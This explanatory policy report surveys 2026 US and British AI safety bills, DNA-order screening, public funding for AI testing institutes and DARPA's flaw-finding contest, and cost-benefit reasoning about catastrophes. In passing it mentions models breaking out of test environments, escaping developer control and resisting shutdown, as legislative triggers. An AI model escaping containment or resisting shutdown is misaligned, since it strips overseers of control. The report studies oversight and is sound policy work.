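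Like the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. It divides the developers it covers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
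| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A public safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; quarterly summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

Counting spending makes it harder for a well-funded laboratory with few customers to escape the heavier duties, as it could under the states' $500 million revenue test. However, the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

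A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum standards for safety frameworks. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of the law's passage and hire an auditor to check that they follow them. This audit is much like the one in Illinois.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would examine unpublished records and systems and report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether those fixes would be enough. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the department licenses the first one that has capacity for a client. If the department takes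 its full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the duty could not start until about a year and a half after the law passes.

The bill counts a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. An IVO would therefore have to weigh an expected loss based on judgement against benefits that are also uncertain, and two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill tries to protect IVOs' independence with conflict-of-interest rules and gives them immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. The immunity might attract firms to a risky line of work, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful.

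The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk more broadly than California's law does, because it includes help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon". That would cover at least some attacks that a person directs. The bill would also require developers to report more incidents. California requires a report on stolen model weights (a model's internal parameters), or on a model its developer can't control, only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition and require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, and interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Officials would hear about many more near misses, including thefts of weights that could give a hacker an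 unrestricted model.

### The emergency order

If an IVO concludes that a model is about to help someone release a pathogen, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then make a preliminary judgement and issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there isn't time.

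A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order with evidence. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order, which requires written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making new findings. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defies an order could spend up to ten years in prison.

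The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" only as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". It gives no probability, so the Secretary would decide how likely a disaster must be to justify an order, and a Secretary who favoured the industry might never issue one. Until there was a final order, courts could review the Secretary's judgement only on constitutional grounds. After that, a judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Delaying review makes sense if the danger is real, since a developer could otherwise keep a dangerous model running while it litigated. But the delay also lets a political appointee shut down a company's main product for weeks, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives developers a reason to worry about that.

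The bill gives developers some protection by making this procedure the only way federal officials, including the president, can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also notes that the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed. But an order would do little about an open-weight model. Although it would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, and would extend to modified versions of the model, it couldn't retrieve copies that strangers had already downloaded.

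The bill was originally part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which its drafters split up because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, while the July text would generally override state rules on the same subjects. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original cosponsor, wants new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker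 pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Bills that would act earlier or later

Several proposals would have the government decide whether an AI model can be released to the public. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy evaluation programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, compliance would be a condition of deployment, with steep daily fines for violations. The tests could prevent an attack if they revealed a dangerous ability, though testers can miss abilities that users later find.

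In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The bill would also place a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

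The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress has set up a federal agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The number of criteria a system must meet is important because current models can already break into AISI's simulated networks. A pause could prevent attacks with models that nobody has built yet, but it wouldn't stop attackers from using the models they already have, which may be enough for a good deal of hacking.

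According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. In a hacking campaign that lasted days, a shutdown could limit the damage. It would help less with biology, because a model might have given advice months before anyone released a pathogen. The Commerce Secretary could issue the FRONTIER Act's emergency order earlier, because it doesn't require an incident. Both orders would work only if the developer controls the computers on which the model runs.

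Other bills would make companies pay for harm. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable if their systems cause harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. The National Law Review notes that it would leave state law in place. Lawsuits punish companies and compensate victims after the harm is done, but the prospect of being sued may also make a company more careful before it releases a product.

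Liability deters less well as the harm gets larger. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a trillion-dollar disaster may worry its managers little more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. A victim must also connect the harm to a particular model. Investigators could probably do that if the agent ran on a company's servers, which keep records, but a hacker who runs an open-weight model at home may leave none. Most hacking causes fairly frequent losses that a company could afford to cover, and for these the bills could work much like other product liability law.

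None of these measures would stop every attack, and they overlap less than their sponsors' descriptions suggest. Testing and audits might keep a dangerous ability out of a product, incident reports might alert officials that one had got out, and a shutdown might cut an attack short. None of them requires a developer to warn a hospital that someone is breaking into its network.

### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

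Companies can already exchange such warnings voluntarily under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A firm that discovers an attack can share technical details, such as the address the attacker used, a sample of the malicious software or the flaw it exploited, so that other firms can block the same attack. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that distributes these details automatically. Before sharing them, a company must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

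Without the 2015 act, a company's lawyers might advise it to keep quiet about an attack. Customers could sue over the disclosure, competitors that exchange information might break antitrust rules, and documents sent to an agency could become public. The act protects companies from these consequences if they follow its procedures. This protection helps to detect and contain attacks, whatever tools the attacker used. AI makes fast warnings more important, because an attacker running many copies of a model could use the same technique on many targets before the first victim warns anyone.

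Congress enacted these protections for ten years. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored them temporarily that November in a short-term funding law. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have renewed them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Few people object to the basic idea, but a law that keeps coming up for renewal is a poor basis for systems that companies need to trust for years.

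Under the act, an AI developer that notices a customer using its model to attack a network may share the technical signs of the attack but doesn't have to. State incident reports go to officials and can arrive days later, and the laws allow agencies to keep them confidential, so network administrators can't rely on them for a warning they could act on within minutes.

### Why DNA orders are a useful checkpoint

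Someone who gets biological advice from a chatbot still needs physical materials. To build a virus from a genetic sequence on a computer, they have to turn the sequence into DNA, or RNA for some viruses. Laboratories usually buy DNA from specialist companies because making long pieces themselves is slow and difficult. The companies see the order before they make anything, so they can refuse it.

Screening orders works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook. Checking orders at a limited number of suppliers is also cheaper than supervising everyone who might use an AI model. But screening would miss an attacker who stole a dangerous microbe or collected one from nature.

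Companies screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, so a match doesn't prove bad intent, and a specialist normally reviews it. The company also checks who the customer is, whether they belong to a real institution and whether the order fits a legitimate project. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while a stranger with a residential address probably doesn't. The company can ask for more information, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

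The quality of this screening varies. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 filled them. No supplier sent a complete virus, and the buyers worked with an organization that could legitimately receive the material, so the test didn't fully show how a stranger would fare in customer checks. But the results suggest that voluntary screening doesn't reliably catch a determined customer.

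AI could weaken the sequence checks further. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize the genes for them. The team helped suppliers update their software, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they couldn't say how many would have been dangerous. The study suggests that screening needs regular testing and updates, and that customer checks still matter even when a sequence looks harmless.

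### What the United States requires, and what it might

No federal statute requires every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Instead, the White House's science office published a framework in 2024 that works through research funding. Scientists who receive federal money for life-science research are supposed to buy only from suppliers that declare they follow the framework. Those suppliers screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records. Similar duties apply to makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA. The framework first called for screening stretches of 200 genetic letters and planned to shorten that to 50 by October 2026, which would make it harder to hide a dangerous gene in short pieces.

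In May 2025, Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline, which has left laboratories and suppliers without a settled standard. Trump's order calls for stronger enforcement but still relies on the terms of federal grants. Individuals and privately funded companies can therefore legally buy from suppliers that do no screening. An attacker is more likely to be one of these buyers than a scientist the framework covers.

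The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, would close much of this gap. The Commerce Department would have to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research, and check that the screening works. This would also help suppliers that already screen, which now compete with firms that save money by not screening. A more modest bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary technical standards.

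A federal requirement would not cover suppliers in other countries, and regulating them would be up to their own governments. Britain has voluntary guidance, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of its Biotech Act. A supplier also can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere, so companies would need some way to compare suspicious orders without revealing their customers' research to competitors.

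## What does government research funding buy?

A company that built a system for comparing suspicious DNA orders across suppliers would pay the whole cost, but most of the benefit would go to its competitors and the public. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others and the provider can't easily exclude people who haven't paid. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods because each can wait for another to pay.

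Software has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on one free program, and a flaw in it gives each of them an expected loss of $1,000. Repairing the flaw would cost $100,000 and save the companies $1 million in total. But no company would spend $100,000 to save itself $1,000, and if the companies tried to split the bill, each would do better by letting the others pay.

AI developers also bear only part of the harm their models could do. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. Developers still fund some protection, since they can lose customers after a scandal and a safer model may sell better. But they have the least reason to fund work that they can't sell and that mostly protects strangers, so public money can add the most there.

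Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), estimates that each pound of public research spending attracts £2 of private research investment and produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. These figures are averages across all fields, and the department gave them while explaining its own budget. They are a poor guide to the value of research on defending against attacks, whose main benefit is the harm it prevents. It is better to judge such research by what particular programmes have produced, such as tools for defenders, measurements that lawmakers can use or expert staff inside government.

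### A prize for finding and repairing software flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that used large language models to find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the targets as real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organizers planted flaws in them, so they knew what the systems should find. According to DARPA (2024), a public algorithm scored the entries and the organizers checked the results.

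DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) shows that the systems improved a great deal between the semifinal and the final.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so older accounts give lower success rates. The 18 real flaws the teams found are better evidence than the planted ones that the systems would be useful outside the competition, because nobody planted them. The teams also supplied 11 repairs for real flaws.

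DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the $152 covers only running a finished system. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $359,000 for all the computing in the final round, including $82,000 for the language models. Neither figure covers two years of the teams' work or the competition's prizes, which DARPA had said would total $29.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in credits for their models.

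Finalists had to agree to release their systems as open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. A company that had developed the same system with its own money would probably have sold it.

DARPA then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this round ended in March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database engine. The government paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. That is far more than $152, but the teams now had to work with each project's maintainers, and their tools had to write reports that a person could read.

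Hospitals, utilities and other operators of essential services have been slower to use the tools. Theori, the South Korean and American team that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five such organizations. Some doubted the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second, had more success in a partnership with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Operators may benefit even without signing an agreement, because their suppliers use many of the open-source components that the teams have repaired.

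Private companies would probably have produced these tools without DARPA, since frontier developers now sell models that find serious flaws. But the competition seems to have made cheap versions available sooner and to more people. A research director at Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching a large program with Claude and learn little. He has a stake in the comparison, but cost matters to a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free program.

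### What do public testing institutes provide?

AISI, the British institute behind the network-attack tests, had a planned budget of £66 million for 2025–26. Under the plan DSIT published in October 2025, it gets £60 million a year from then until 2029–30 to "maintain current operations", though inflation will reduce what that sum can buy.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the budget documents use the older name. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director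 tells lawmakers* notes that CAISI received the same amount in each of the previous two years, while AI models became far more capable.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, because it adds a $10 million federal loan, spread over two years, to CAISI's funding. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

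Both institutes depend on developers to give them access to models before release, and AISI appears to have made better use of it. Transformer found that the safety documentation published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with the difference in the institutes' staff and funding.

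A developer can act on such a finding immediately by strengthening a model's safeguards, but lawmakers need a test that different people can apply to different models and get comparable results. The state laws rely on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A regulator can't base a rule directly on a dangerous ability until someone has worked out how to test for it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made this argument for CAISI in January, saying that its evaluations help create a "regulatory toolbox" for agencies that oversee particular industries (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*).

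The FRONTIER Act would increase the need for this work. Commerce Department officials who had never tested a frontier model would struggle to write the standards the Act calls for, or to tell a competent assessor from a poor one.

Publication also matters, because unpublished tests can inform the White House, but state legislators and outside scientists can't check or use the results. In June, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, Transformer reports. In August, members of Congress started asking why, according to AP.

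### Hiring experts, and listening to them

A testing institute also brings people into government who might otherwise work only for AI companies. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at CAISI, once led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI. These officials can explain an alarming result to a minister within hours, without asking the developer what it means.

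Experts with these skills can earn much more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI needed money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators from both parties introduced in February, would give agencies broader authority to hire technical AI experts. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the bill would also create prize competitions and give CAISI a permanent legal basis.

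Funding hasn't protected CAISI's staff from politics. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and in early November the centre still had no permanent head. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move might give CAISI's experts more influence over decisions, but, as critics told AP, it might also make it easier for political advisers to suppress findings they don't like.

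Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though CAISI seems to have tested one of them just beforehand. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and appears to have more influence across government. This may be partly because it has a larger budget and senior officials want its advice.

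### Grants for research with no obvious finish line

Judges would struggle to award a prize for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend, because nobody knows what a solution would look like. AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund for this work, began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian government. Pooling their money partly avoids a common problem with public goods, where each funder waits for others to pay.

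AISI also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security, including misuse and the protection of critical systems. The fund's grants go up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Smaller grants let AISI back more ideas but exclude projects that need a large team or a lot of computing power.

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body modelled partly on DARPA, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a more narrowly focused programme. The researchers first describe mathematically the part of the world where an AI system will act, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes would be unsafe. A second system, the "gatekeeper", then checks a proof that the first system's actions will keep the chance of those outcomes below a set limit. The proof covers only what the researchers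 described, so a hazard they left out could still cause an accident. Engineers have good mathematical models of electricity grids but nothing comparable for everything a user might do with a chatbot's advice, so this approach looks more promising for controlling machinery than for preventing biological misuse.

None of these grant programmes has yet produced a result as clear as DARPA's 43 repaired flaws. A grant can also succeed by showing that an approach doesn't work, which saves other researchers time but gives a minister little to announce.

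The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, made the largest recent American request for biology funding. In April 2025 it asked for at least $15 billion over five years, much of it to help American biotechnology compete with China's. Congress put some of the commission's recommendations into the fiscal 2026 NDAA, including restrictions on government business with certain Chinese companies. But it has not appropriated the $15 billion as a package, and only part of that money would have gone to preventing attacks.

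### How do these sums compare with defence spending?

The White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The $11 million figure is slightly higher than the $10 million that Congress specified. The larger budget would pay for testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing Chinese models. At the same time, the administration wants to cut total funding for the laboratory programmes of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

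The White House asked for far more to build military AI systems. MeriTalk reports requests for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Both requests depend on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Senate appropriators instead put $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them into their draft of the regular defence bill.

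| Purpose | Fiscal year | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 2026 | $10 million | Enacted |
| CAISI | 2027 | $28 million | Requested |
| Drone production | 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested through reconciliation |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure for defence | 2027 | $46 billion | Requested through reconciliation |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | 2027 | $6.2 billion | In the Senate committee's draft |

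The drone production request is about 1,900 times the request for CAISI, but it may never become law. Senator Chris Coons considers Congress "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a report that appears beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The $6.2 billion is a safer comparison, and it is still more than 200 times the CAISI request. Factories and weapons cost more than computer tests, so the ratio can't show how much CAISI should get, but CAISI could grow several times over without noticeably affecting the defence budget.

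Other parts of the civilian budget would shrink. MeriTalk reports that the White House proposed cutting $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies and public bodies protect their networks and has lost nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025. In July, the administration pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed science, though overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). AI tools for scientists may bring large benefits, but they can't replace staff who help hospitals secure their networks.

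The Pentagon's request also includes the two-thirds budget cut for its operational testing office that the Arms Control Association reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office in 2025 to cut its staff by about half. The Senate's draft NDAA would give the office new duties that require repeated trials and people to design them. Congress has not passed a fiscal 2027 defence appropriations bill, so it has yet to decide on the budget cut. If it approves both the cut and the new duties, the office could lack the money and staff to carry out the required tests properly.

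### Could the research help attackers?

Tools that find software flaws can also help people exploit them. Nick Reese, a former emerging technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that they are an opportunity for defenders and a potential advantage for attackers. DARPA's requirement to publish the systems increases this risk, because anyone can run them and their release can't be undone.

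DARPA designed the contest to favour defenders. It rewarded teams for repairing flaws as well as finding them, and the teams reported real flaws to the software's maintainers. Defenders also have an advantage because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Attackers can already use capable open-weight models, so withholding DARPA's tools would do little to hinder them.

This defence works only if people install the repairs. Hospitals and utilities may run old equipment that they can't easily test or update, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that many infrastructure operators have trouble testing repairs on customized devices. Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw to attackers before every machine is fixed. Public spending on new tools therefore does more good when there is also money and staff to install the repairs, which is one reason the proposed cyber agency cuts matter.

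The objection is stronger in biology, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. Research on whether models could help make a pathogen might give an attacker useful instructions if the researchers published everything. Funders can reduce that risk by using harmless substitutes, as the Cambridge trial did, and by restricting the most sensitive results. They can also spend more on defences that give attackers little help, such as better screening of DNA orders.

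### Could funding become a substitute for rules?

A politician who doesn't want to regulate AI companies can fund a testing institute and claim to have acted, but the institute might achieve little. For example, neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to follow CAISI's advice, as Transformer points out, so its tests could find a serious danger without leading to any change.

Some evidence suggests that testing and legislation develop separately. Britain has the better-funded institute, AISI, but no law like California's for frontier developers. Three American states passed such laws without first building a similar institute. These few cases suggest that advocates can't count on test results to produce laws. They don't show that funding makes governments less likely to legislate, since without AISI Britain might have had neither the testing nor a law.

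Refusing to fund research until a law passes would still be a poor response, because developing tests and training people takes time, and a legislature that acts in a hurry after an attack will need both. Funding can also come with duties. Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent, H.R. 9363, would define its responsibilities and authorize $20 million a year. He told the July hearing that CAISI would eventually need about $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because he couldn't yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer adds that a House rule currently caps what such a bill can authorize at $20 million.

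Even if H.R. 9363 passed, it wouldn't compel a developer to fix a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would come closer, by combining outside assessment with the power to restrict a model. An institute's research would help officials use that power well, and developers would have a reason to take the research seriously because officials could restrict their models.

### Are annual budgets too slow?

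Congress is supposed to pass 12 spending bills before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. It finished the fiscal 2026 defence bill on 3 February, four months late and after a partial government shutdown, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package*. For fiscal 2027, the House had passed three of the 12 bills by 30 November and the Senate none, so none had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

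Temporary funding keeps agencies running at roughly last year's level until 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the appropriations committee, told reporters he expected another temporary measure lasting until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House budget office has prepared for one lasting until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Under temporary funding, CAISI would generally have to wait for its proposed increase, and agencies usually can't start new programmes.

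A six-month delay is long in this field. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it within the same year. An institute that gets its money late may therefore spend it testing for dangers that newer models have already gone beyond.

The Pentagon's experience with a large one-time payment is discouraging. In 2025 Congress used reconciliation to give it about $150 billion outside the normal budget. Nearly a year later, officials had committed only half of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee wants "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" instead. Appropriators have an interest in defending the annual process that gives them their power, but the slow spending supports their point that passing a law quickly doesn't guarantee quick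 results.

Multi-year plans help more. AISI knows its planned budget until 2029–30, so it can offer researchers longer contracts and start building a test before it knows which model it will test first. DSIT can also move some money between years or away from disappointing projects. But a fixed plan, such as AISI's flat budget, may fall behind if the threat grows faster than expected.

An agency can act even faster with flexible money it already has. DARPA announced its extra $1.4 million on the day it named the winners of its competition, and the teams had found 83 flaws within about seven months. The contestants had already built their systems, and DARPA's staff knew how to judge the results.

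## Is it worth paying to prevent a catastrophe that is unlikely?

To judge whether a larger budget for CAISI would be good value, economists would compare its cost with the expected loss it prevents. Under their standard test, a measure is worth paying for if

cost < reduction in probability × loss

Suppose a programme costs $28 million, the amount the White House has requested for CAISI, and guards against a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the programme lowers the probability of the disaster by one in a thousand, it prevents an expected loss of $100 million and is worth the money. If it lowers the probability by only one in ten thousand, the expected loss it prevents is $10 million, which is less than the programme costs. So it can make sense to pay to reduce an unlikely danger, and a programme against a likely one can be a waste if it barely changes the probability.

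### Putting a dollar value on deaths

To apply the test to deaths, government agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL). It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to make their death this year less likely by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $14.2 million. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

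If each death counts as a loss of $14.2 million, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion, or $4,800 trillion. The table compares this with the losses from an attack about as deadly as COVID-19 was in the United States and from one that kills 50 people, which is roughly the threshold for a catastrophic harm in the state AI laws.

| Deaths | Loss | Value of cutting the probability by 1 in 1,000 | Value of cutting it by 1 in 1 million | Cut needed to justify $28 million |
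|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | $4.8 quadrillion | $4.8 trillion | $4.8 billion | About 1 in 170 million |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | $14.2 billion | $14.2 million | About 1 in 510,000 |
| 50 | $710 million | $710,000 | $710 | About 1 in 25 |

The loss of $4.8 quadrillion is more than 160 times what the US economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from people's choices about small risks, so it makes more sense when applied to small changes in risk. On these figures, cutting the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, is worth $14,200 to each American, and cutting it by one in a million is worth $14.20.

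Experts also disagree about the value of a statistical life (VSL). The Transportation Department's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the figure for children, Kip Viscusi, a leading economist in the field, objected that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to the Federal Register (2026). These disputes change the answer by a factor of two or three, whereas the amount by which a policy reduces the probability of a catastrophe could change it by a factor of a thousand or more. Nobody has measured that reduction for any AI policy.

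### How much spending can the test justify?

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied this arithmetic to extreme dangers in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews the book's four main cases: asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner argued that all four deserved more attention and that cost-benefit analysis could handle them. According to a hostile review from the Mises Institute, one of his remedies was a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of risky experiments.

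Posner also suggested working backwards from a budget. Dividing what a government spends on a danger by the potential loss gives the probability implied by that spending, and officials can then ask whether they believe the danger is that unlikely. The last column of the table shows a similar calculation for CAISI. Someone who thinks the $28 million is poor value against an attack that kills a million people has to believe either that CAISI would reduce the attack's probability by less than one in 510,000 or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

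Shulman and Thornley expect that a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI. The package includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They consider only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one occurred.

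Shulman and Thornley then assume that the package would cut the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They reduce this to $646 billion by assuming that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later. The package still passes a cost-benefit test, even though they count only American lives and leave out any benefit to later generations.

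Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend that figure, Shulman and Thornley imagine many possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a modest claim but admit that a full defence would take more detail. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would stop being worth its cost if the reduction fell to about 0.06 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

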